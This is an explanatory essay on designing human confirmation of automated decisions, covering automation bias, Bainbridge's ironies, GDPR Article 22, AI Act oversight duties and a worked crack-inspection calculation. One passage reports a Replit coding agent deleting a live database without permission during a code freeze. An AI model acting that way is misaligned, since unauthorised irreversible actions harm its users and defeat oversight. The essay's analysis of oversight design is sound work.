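# Human confirmation of automated safety decisions: where it helps, where it fails and how to design it

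## What human confirmation of an automated decision is

Human confirmation of an automated decision is a safety arrangement in which a machine tests something and gives a verdict, which a person must accept or reject before anyone acts on it. Pilots, physicians, factory inspectors and software developers all do this work. For example, a machine in an aircraft maintenance shop might scan metal parts with ultrasound and mark each one "sound" or "cracked". An inspector looks at the mark and the scan on a screen and presses a button to agree or disagree. The shop returns a "sound" part to an aircraft or scraps a "cracked" one only after the inspector agrees.

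The confirmation step is the moment when the inspector presses the button, and the person who presses it is the operator, whatever their job title. The operator confirms an automated test decision, which is a decision that a machine reaches by applying a test to evidence. Often this is a verdict on a case: sound or cracked for a part, normal or abnormal for a medical scan, allow or block for a command that a program is about to run. It may also be a choice of which test to run next. Suppose the invented machine can follow a doubtful ultrasound scan with an X-ray, or release the part without one. Releasing the part is also a decision, and a harder one to confirm, because the inspector has to judge how useful an X-ray would be without seeing it.

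### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A miss is a dangerous case that the machine marks as safe, here a cracked part marked "sound". A false alarm is a safe case that the machine marks as dangerous. The number of each that the inspector sees depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that are actually dangerous.

In this invented example, the machine scans 10,000 parts a year, and 100 of them have cracks, a base rate of 1 percent. It finds 90 of the cracked parts and misses 10. It also wrongly marks 5 percent of the 9,900 sound parts as cracked, producing 495 false alarms. So only 90 of the 585 parts marked cracked have a crack, about 15 percent. Of the 9,415 parts marked sound, 10 have a crack, roughly one in 940.

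The inspector therefore uses the same two buttons for two different jobs. One is checking reported cracks, most of which are false alarms. The other is checking parts the machine reports as sound, where it is almost never wrong but an error can bring down an aircraft.

Long runs of false alarms may also change how people search. In April 2025, two men allegedly carried firearms into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, past automated weapon scanners and the staff who searched people the scanners had flagged. Early accounts blamed human error. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that places less blame on the individual searchers, who had many people to check in a short time and may have lost faith in a scanner whose alarms were overwhelmingly false.

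### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers describe the human role by its place in a control loop. A person in the loop takes part in each cycle of the machine's operation, while a person on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary. A system with nobody in or on the loop is fully automatic.

For a confirmation step, a good way to tell these apart is to see what happens when the person does nothing. If the inspector in the example goes to lunch, the parts pile up on the bench because each one needs a press of the button. That is confirmation, and the inspector is in the loop. If the machine instead sends every part onward by itself and the inspector has a stop button, every part goes through during lunch. The inspector is then on the loop, and doing nothing counts as consent.

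A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how supervision on the loop can fail. A test car from the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel who could brake or steer at any time. Chiodo and colleagues set out the timeline from the official investigation. The car's software detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, for example as a vehicle or a bicycle. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee, who had been looking down for about six seconds, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. A confirmation step would not have helped, because a car at speed cannot wait for someone to press "agree". Confirmation has the drawback of delaying decisions, so it suits those that can wait.

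"Human oversight" is a broader term that includes confirmation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, though they also find that the field still lacks a common understanding of the term. In their scheme, confirmation is a form of real-time error detection, in which the operator examines one output and can override it before it does harm. They distinguish this from handover, as when a driver takes over from a car that has reached the limit of its abilities, and from "systemic" oversight, as when an engineer studies a month of verdicts and retrains the machine.

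### How much the person can change

People in the loop can have very different amounts of influence over an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements by that influence, using a car route planner as an example.

In an arrangement called trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner shows one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In an endpoint action, the planner shows several routes, perhaps with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In an involved interaction, the driver enters only that they want to visit a sibling. The planner asks when they want to go, what luggage they will take and whether anyone will travel with them, and each answer shapes the next question. The planner may then suggest a route, but it may also suggest taking the train or travelling on another day, nearer the sibling's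 birthday.

A yes-or-no confirmation is like the single route, and it is the weakest of the three arrangements. If the planner has overlooked a good road, refusing its proposal does not help the driver find that road. Refusal also teaches the driver nothing about how the planner reached its result, whereas every question in a longer exchange gives some clue to what the machine is working on. Because the person has so little to do, Chiodo and colleagues expect this arrangement to be especially prone to human failings: fatigue, too much trust in the machine, or lack of courage to stop a process that everyone else expects to continue.

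Where exactly the invented inspector falls depends on a detail that is easy to overlook, namely what the "disagree" button does. If it sets the part aside and nothing more, the inspector can only stop the machine. If it changes the mark from "sound" to "cracked", or back again, the inspector chooses the final verdict, which is an endpoint action, if a very small one. (By timing the inspector is in the loop either way. Chiodo and colleagues place stop-only arrangements on the loop, because they go by what the person can change and pay no attention to when.)

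An inspector must be able to do the machine's job to use the stronger button, which replaces a wrong verdict with a right one, but only needs to notice that something is off to use the weaker button, which stops a part. Chiodo and colleagues observe that published designs for human involvement tend to let people correct a result but not abort the task. An organisation whose inspectors are good at noticing problems but poor at identifying them may do better with the weaker button and a second, slower examination of the parts they stop.

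That is one reason for caution about the broader recommendation in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that designers should aim for involved interaction where they can. The argument concerns what a person could contribute, and it is based on theory, existing literature and consultations with AI startups. The paper includes no experiment comparing the accuracy of the three arrangements. It also acknowledges that long exchanges tire people, let biases accumulate, can hide shallow engagement behind a large number of answers, and make it harder to say who was responsible for the result. A series of questions is sometimes the practical choice, since twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between more than a million options. But people on an inspection line with 10,000 parts to clear can hardly answer a series of questions about each one.

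### Automation bias

The best-known human failing at a confirmation step is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms of it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an inspector might pass a part with a visible crack because no warning came up. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction. The inspector might scrap a part whose scan is clean because the machine marked it "cracked".

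This can happen even when the machine isn't clever. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who ran local branches. Those who relied on the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty. Expertise doesn't fully protect people from it either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced readers as well as beginners.

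Agreement alone is not evidence of bias. The invented machine correctly marks 9,405 parts "sound", and an inspector doing the job properly would agree with all of those marks. A biased inspector who never looks at the scans would leave the same record on those parts. Their records would differ only where the machine is wrong. Two measures are therefore more informative about an operator than the agreement rate: the catch rate, which is the share of the machine's wrong verdicts that the operator corrects, and the number of wrongful overrides, in which the operator reverses a correct verdict.

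The EDPS reasons that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of the operator's formal role. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. Quasi-automation has practical consequences because some legal duties depend on whether a human really took part.

### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's ironies

Early writing on the division of labour between people and machines took the form of lists. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published one in which he assigned judgement, improvisation and the detection of faint signals to people, and speed, force and deduction to machines. The list was useful for dividing tasks between the two, but was little help with tasks that a person and a machine do together.

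Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, addressed that problem for remote-controlled underwater vehicles. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and no robot could yet work alone on the seabed, so some mix of human and computer control was the only realistic option. Their answer included a scale of ten levels of automation. Sheridan later explained, in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

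At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5, the confirmation step, it carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, so silence counts as consent rather than refusal. From level 7 upward it acts first and informs the person afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person at all.

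Most people know the scale from a condensed list. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original, a three-page table whose title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later users applied it to whole systems and teams. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels can be ranked. A computer that only draws up a short list is low on the scale, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer's filtering may determine the decision. The same would be true of an inspection machine that chose which three of a part's hundred scan images the inspector sees.

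Many later scales nonetheless derive from this one. Carmakers and regulators use levels of driving automation, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels for software agents that carry out tasks for a user. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver", whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" among the open problems at that level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has since adopted the five levels in a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves.

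*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the most influential objection to leaving a person in charge of a machine's work. It discusses process plants and, to a lesser extent, cockpits. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automation leaves people least practised at these tasks. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so years of watching can turn an expert back into a beginner, who must then take control when something has already gone wrong. Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants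 of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge remarked that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

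Bainbridge's argument about checking bears most directly on confirmation. She concluded that the human monitor has "an impossible task". An organisation installs the machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. If the rules for a decision can be written out in full, a computer applies them faster and to more variables than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what standard the operator could use.

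A confirmation step avoids part of this problem. The inspector receives each case individually, so nobody has to watch hours of uneventful running for the right moment to step in. Inspectors still lose practice, however. Among the parts that the invented machine marks "sound", the inspector will see only ten cracks a year, which is little practice at finding them. The argument that the operator's task is impossible applies fully only when the operator has just the same evidence as the machine. It is weaker when the operator has independent evidence, meaning information about the case that does not come from the machine. For example, an inspector who can clean the part and examine it under a magnifying lamp does not have to be better than the machine at reading ultrasound.

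## Deciding what the confirmation is for

There are six common reasons to have a person confirm a machine's decision: to catch its errors, add facts it lacks, pause before irreversible harm, place responsibility on someone, respect the people affected, and learn how a new system behaves. What the person needs depends on the reason. An aircraft inspector, for example, may need a magnifying lamp, the aircraft's logbook or only a stop button. One confirmation step can serve several of these purposes, but a step designed for one may be useless for another.

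### Catching errors and adding facts

The most familiar reason for human confirmation is that a person may catch some of the machine's mistakes. This assumes that the operator tends to be right when the machine is wrong and rarely reverses its correct decisions. Even an excellent inspector doesn't help if they overlook the same faint cracks as the machine.

Bainbridge doubted that anyone can check a machine that outperforms them. The promise of a human check can also make the machine worse. The EDPS warns that organisations treat the operator as a safety net and then put less effort into testing the system. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or wrong for the patient. The providers relied on oncologists to notice the errors, but many doctors had too little time, or understood the system too poorly, to challenge it. An organisation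 that wants confirmation to catch the machine's errors should therefore decide how accurate the machine must be without human help. It should also let the operator examine the evidence properly and change the verdict, and then measure how many of the errors the operator catches.

Another reason for confirmation is that the operator may have independent evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on overseeing autonomous AI, proves that if two cases leave the same record but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record must give both the same answer and so will get one wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. For example, two aircraft parts could have identical scans even though one went through a hard landing and has a crack too tight for ultrasound to show. Ten inspectors looking only at the scans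 could not tell the parts apart, but an inspector who also had the logbook might.

Li and colleagues accept that data, sensors and automatic checks can supply the missing information, so their proof does not show that a person must do it. If the shop knows in advance that hard landings matter, software will look them up in the logbook more reliably than a tired inspector. The case for a person is stronger when the information is something nobody thought to record, such as a mechanic's remark that the part had been rattling. To supply this kind of information, the inspector needs access to the part and to the people who removed it, and a screen with space to write down what the scan does not show, rather than one that asks "agree or disagree?"

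### Pausing before irreversible harm

A coding agent from the company Replit once deleted a live database without permission during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Li and colleagues cite the case in discussing when to check an AI system that is working through a long task. If each step is right with a probability of at least *p*, given that all the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps are all right with a probability of at least *p* to the power *L*. With *p* at 0.95, that lower bound is about 51 percent for 13 steps and 49 percent for 14, so guaranteeing at least even odds means checking at least every 13 steps. A check at step 13 would not stop the agent from deleting a database at step four, so Li and colleagues also put checks directly before irreversible actions.

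A pause makes sense if the delay would do less harm than the mistake, and if the operator can do something useful with the time. But pausing does not require anyone's judgement. A backup makes a deletion reversible, and an interlock, a built-in barrier that blocks a dangerous action without anyone's decision, could stop all deletions during a freeze. In the inspection shop, scrapping a sound part is irreversible, but keeping rejected parts on a shelf for a month would delay the scrapping as well as an inspector would.

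The case for confirmation is stronger when no such trick is available, for instance when a part is about to go into an aircraft that flies that evening. The inspector should then confirm the release of the part rather than the reading of the scan, and the part must be held unless the inspector confirms. The inspector only needs the power to refuse the release, not to change the machine's verdict.

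### Placing responsibility on a person

Some organisations mainly want a signature, because they think a named person will take more care and anyone harmed will have someone to hold to account. Holding the signer to account is fair only if they had a real chance of preventing the harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both, the operators were blamed more than the automation that had shaped what they could see and do. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the employee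 at the wheel but not Uber.

A confirmation step can easily create a moral crumple zone, even by accident. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, so an adviser who let a wrong category stand was formally the person who had decided. In practice, advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

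The organisation can be responsible for a decision without a signature, which also raises the question of what the signature adds. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a discounted fare after the trip. As Li and colleagues recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected this.

An organisation that still wants a signature should check that the signer has a means of intervening, the relevant information, real authority to override, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS takes these four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. These conditions are also a reasonable test of whether it would be fair to blame the signer. If the shop cannot meet all four, the manager who bought the machine should sign instead.

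### Respecting the people affected

Someone whose loan application fails may feel that a person ought to have looked at it, even if that person would have been no more accurate than the software. The premise is that people are owed human consideration in decisions about their lives. But a clerk who presses "agree" in a back office has not considered the applicant in any sense the applicant would recognise. Some applicants would also rather have the more accurate decision than the more human one. If respect is the purpose, the organisation needs someone who will hear the applicant, explain the decision and reopen it if necessary. (Aircraft parts have no such claim, and what passengers want from an inspection is accuracy.)

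The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns this idea into law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Further limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

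An organisation might hope to escape Article 22 by having someone confirm the machine's output. The leading case on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court, and usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

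The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would create a loophole. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under the special rules for automated decisions, and the lender could not give one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The judges also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person never invokes it. Scoring remains lawful where an exception applies, and they left the German court to decide whether German law supplied one.

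The case concerned one organisation that produced a score and another that made the decision. It did not settle how much thought a clerk must give to a score before the clerk's own decision stops being "solely" automated. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Court looked at the whole process of granting a loan and not just at who held formal authority, so a decision can be automated under Article 22 even when a responsible person has the power to decide otherwise. The safer course is to follow the EDPS, which recommends as a matter of practice that an organisation treat a system as if it decided alone where operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

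Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed a revision that, according to the campaign group EDRi (2026), would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states dropped the idea. The member states announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and were then heading into negotiations on the final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

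### Learning how a new system behaves

A shop that has just bought an inspection machine does not know how often it will be wrong on the shop's own parts. The shop would learn most by having inspectors work as they did before while the machine runs in the background, then comparing the two sets of verdicts. Having inspectors confirm every machine verdict for a few months would also provide some information, provided the early parts resemble the later ones and someone studies the disagreements. But it is a poor way to collect data, because an inspector who has already seen "sound" on the screen is more likely to agree, so agreement is weak evidence that the machine is right.

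Even then, misses are hard to study because they are rare. Of 500 parts that the hypothetical machine marks "sound", an average of about 0.5 will be cracked, so the shop could X-ray all 500 and quite possibly find no cracks. If the shop does use confirmation for learning, inspectors should record their own verdict before they see the machine's. The step should also have an end date, or it may continue long after anyone has stopped learning from it.

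### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements.

The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that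 enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations properly and monitor it, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the possible tendency to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
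- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

None of this requires every system to have a confirmation step. A system that acts by itself, with a supervisor at a stop button, could comply if that arrangement suits the risk.

Article 14 requires confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd (paragraph 5). The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt only where the two-person rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

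The Act's explanatory recital 73 makes the rule less demanding than it sounds. In the copy published by the consultancy DATUREX, the two people may belong to the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Automatically recording their separate verifications in the system's logs can also be enough. Meeting the requirement does not guarantee that the second person will catch much that the first one missed.

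These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), which includes remote biometric identification, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them (Annex I), moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the original dates. A system on the market before its date generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

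The invented inspection machine probably falls outside Article 14 of the AI Act. Civil aviation has its own safety law, and only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to AI in aviation products. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. A scanner in a workshop may not even be a safety component, so the shop cannot simply copy the purpose of its confirmation from the Act.

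### Can people do what the rules assume?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that allow governments to use controversial algorithms on condition that a person oversees them. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they do override an algorithm they often pick the wrong cases. Green argues that an oversight rule can therefore be worse than useless, because it offers little protection but legitimises systems that might otherwise have met more resistance. The false reassurance makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed system and to blame the overseer when it fails.

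The argument depends heavily on the word "cannot", but Green's evidence is about how people have performed in particular arrangements, and they might perform better in a better one. The evidence also mostly concerns confirmation as a way of catching errors. An official who hears an applicant's side may be doing something worthwhile even if the official is bad at spotting faulty predictions. If the evidence is right, the argument does establish that nobody should assume a human check works just because a rule requires one.

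Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) likewise assumes that overseers will be fallible or have bad incentives, and it borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as collective decisions and duties to give reasons.

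Outside review matters because an organisation can be the source of the problem. The EDPS reports experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving oversight to the same company's board would not obviously help. Institutional review also covers the system as a whole. A committee that approves a scanner in March cannot notice a cracked part in June, so it can decide whether a confirmation step is worth having but cannot replace one.

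Another reply to Green is to place legal duties on the companies that build and use the system. The AI Act does this to some extent. It requires human oversight under Article 14 in addition to setting requirements on accuracy, data, documentation and cybersecurity, so a provider cannot lawfully substitute human oversight for a working system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties should make it harder for companies to use the overseer as a moral crumple zone.

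This reply is weak on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, but it requires only that providers enable people to "remain aware" of it. A provider could read this as a duty to put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because the article requires oversight to be effective, so they think providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely. However, providers can't control many of its causes, such as workload, training and tiredness. Deployers have more control over these, yet the Act does not mention automation bias among their duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 can plausibly be read to imply such a duty.

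Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong confirmation does not prove bias, since a careful operator can also be wrong, and re-running a case as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could, for example, check time stamps for signs of inattention. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer against which to judge the operator's decision. In one of their examples, the provider of a hiring system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system then picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent. An operator who approves this may be deferring to the machine, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate is too small to show unfairness.

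They also point to a perverse incentive. A provider could protect itself from complaints about automation bias by designing its system to make operators doubt it. Operators would then wrongly override correct decisions, harming the deployer and the people those decisions were about.

As a remedy, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They looked to standards because they thought an amendment to the Act unlikely. Legislators did amend it in 2026, but left Article 14 alone. They also weakened a separate duty on staff training: organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", the Future of Privacy Forum notes, only to support its development. Without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, warn Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test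 for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

### A statement of purpose

Green's demand for a written justification is useful for a private workshop too. The invented inspection shop can quickly rule out some of the possible reasons for confirmation. Its decisions are not about people, so respect for the person affected does not apply. It already knows the machine's error rates, so it does not need the confirmation step to learn them. And it would be rash to expect inspectors to read ultrasound better than the machine.

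That leaves the inspector two things to contribute: independent evidence about the part and a pause before it flies or is scrapped. The shop could write this down as follows.

> The inspector adds what the scanner lacks, which is the part's history and a direct look at its surface. The company does not rely on the inspector to re-read the ultrasound. No part returns to an aircraft or goes to scrap until an inspector agrees. An inspector who has a doubt holds the part, without needing a manager's permission, and a second examination by another method decides what happens to it. The inspector is responsible for examining the part and recording the result honestly, while the company is responsible for the scanner, the time it allows for inspection, and any crack that a careful inspector could not have found. Every six months the company will count the cracks that inspectors caught and the sound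 parts that they held up. If the step is not worthwhile, the company will change or replace it.

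## Calculating what a confirming operator adds

The inspection shop plans to count the cracks its inspectors catch and the sound parts they delay. It can estimate both numbers before anyone starts work, using the machine's error rates and a guess at the inspectors'. This simple calculation can show that a conscientious inspector may pass more cracked parts for flight than the machine would alone.

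### Which verdicts the operator reviews

Suppose the invented shop buys a better scanner. Of the 10,000 parts it scans in a year, 100 have cracks, as before. The new scanner flags 95 of these and misses 5, and it wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 sound parts. It therefore marks 293 parts "cracked" and 9,707 "sound".

In design A, the inspector reviews only the flagged parts. The design is appealing because few parts are flagged and two thirds of the flags are false. The inspector upholds 90 percent of the true alarms and dismisses 70 percent of the false ones, and every dismissed part returns to an aircraft. False alarms fall from 198 to about 59. But the inspector also dismisses a tenth of the real cracks that the machine flagged, 9.5 on average, which raises expected misses from the machine's 5 to 14.5.

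In design B, the inspector reviews only the 9,707 parts that the machine passed. The inspector finds one of the five missed cracks and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the sound parts, about 97. Misses fall from five to four, and false alarms rise to about 295.

| Arrangement (invented example) | Parts reviewed | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0 | 5 | 198 | 203 |
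| Design A: review flagged parts | 293 | 14.5 | 59 | 74 |
| Design B: review passed parts | 9,707 | 4 | 295 | 299 |
| Both designs together | 10,000 | 13.5 | 156 | 170 |

The errors a confirming operator can reduce depend on which automated decisions they review. An inspector who sees only alarms can clear false ones but cannot find a crack that raised no alarm, and the reverse is true for an inspector who sees only passed parts.

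Design A looks much better than design B by two common measures of success, although it nearly triples the number of cracked parts that fly. It raises the share of correct verdicts from 98.0 to 99.3 percent, and its inspector has a catch rate of 70 percent, against 20 percent in design B.

To choose between the designs, the shop has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. Design A removes 139 false alarms but adds 9.5 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Design B adds 97 false alarms to prevent one miss, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 97 times as bad, before counting the inspector's time. Between those figures, the machine does better alone. For a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft, a miss is probably well over 97 times as bad as a false alarm, which favours B and rules out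 A.

Much of the harm in design A comes from letting the inspector dismiss the machine's flags. About one in 16 of the 148 parts that the inspector clears has a crack, compared with one in 1,941 of the parts that the machine passes. The shop's statement of purpose avoids this problem because an inspector with a doubt can only hold a part for a second examination. If the inspector reviews both the flagged and the passed parts under that rule, and the second examination is always right, the shop has 4 misses and 59 false alarms, fewer of each than with the machine alone. This requires about 246 second examinations. But the shop could also send all 293 flagged parts straight to the second examination, without an inspector, and have 5 misses and no false alarms. Compared with that alternative, using the inspector prevents one missed crack a year.

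Radiologists in hospitals often review both the scans an AI tool flags and the scans it clears. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans, from a hospital system that was introducing an AI tool to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84 percent of the tool's positive findings and 97 percent of its negative ones. At those rates, they would still have overturned more negatives than positives in total if the tool flagged fewer than about one scan in six.

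They initially rejected 30 percent of the positive findings, but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the tool, or they may have stopped checking it, and agreement rates cannot show which. Some individuals rejected half of the positives, while others accepted nearly all. A shop that uses a single figure for "the inspector" in its calculation should therefore also try a pessimistic one.

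### Shared blind spots

A catch rate of one in five is plausible even for an inspector who recognises 90 percent of the cracks in the flagged pile, because the cracks that a machine misses are not a random sample. Many will be faint, and people find faint cracks difficult too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an example from breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose also tend to be hard for AI. Physicians in an experiment with heart sounds, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, also struggled to notice when the system had gone wrong.

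A short formula gives the effect of this overlap. Let *m*₁ be the machine's miss rate and *m*₂ the inspector's. If their misses had nothing to do with each other, both would miss a crack with probability *m*₁ × *m*₂. If they tend to miss the same cracks, the probability is higher:

P(both miss) = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between the machine's misses and the inspector's. The formula comes from giving each cracked part two scores, one for the machine and one for the inspector, each 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the scores is the share of cracks that both miss, minus the share that both would miss if their misses were independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, each √(*m*(1 − *m*)), gives *r*, and rearranging that equation gives the formula. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for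 AI Safety* (2026) calls this covariance "excess joint error" and shows that if each party's accuracy stays the same, more overlap leaves fewer cases in which the person could correct the machine.

If the machine misses 5 percent of cracks and the inspector misses 10 percent, 0.5 percent get past both when their errors are independent. If *r* is 0.3, about 2.5 percent get past both, five times as many. The inspector still finds 90 percent of all cracks, but only about half of those that the machine misses. A correlation of 0.3 is larger than it may sound, because with these miss rates *r* cannot exceed about 0.69, the value at which the inspector misses every crack that the machine misses.

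The inspector in the two designs does worse than that. The inspector misses 9.5 of the 95 flagged cracks and 4 of the 5 unflagged ones, which gives a miss rate of 13.5 percent and a correlation of about 0.45.

Designers who ignore the correlation between human and machine errors will overrate human checks. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that people should judge AI safety assistants by how reliable the human and the AI are together, since even a modest assistant helps if its errors are only weakly correlated with the human's. In its example, a researcher identifies 80 percent of hazards and the AI 70 percent. Multiplying the miss rates gives 6 percent of hazards missed by both, but the figure rises to 11.5 percent if *r* is 0.3. The argument also depends on harm occurring only when both miss the hazard. This is true of design B, where either the machine or the inspector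 can stop a part. In design A, a cracked part flies if either of them passes it, so a second checker creates another way for cracked parts to get through.

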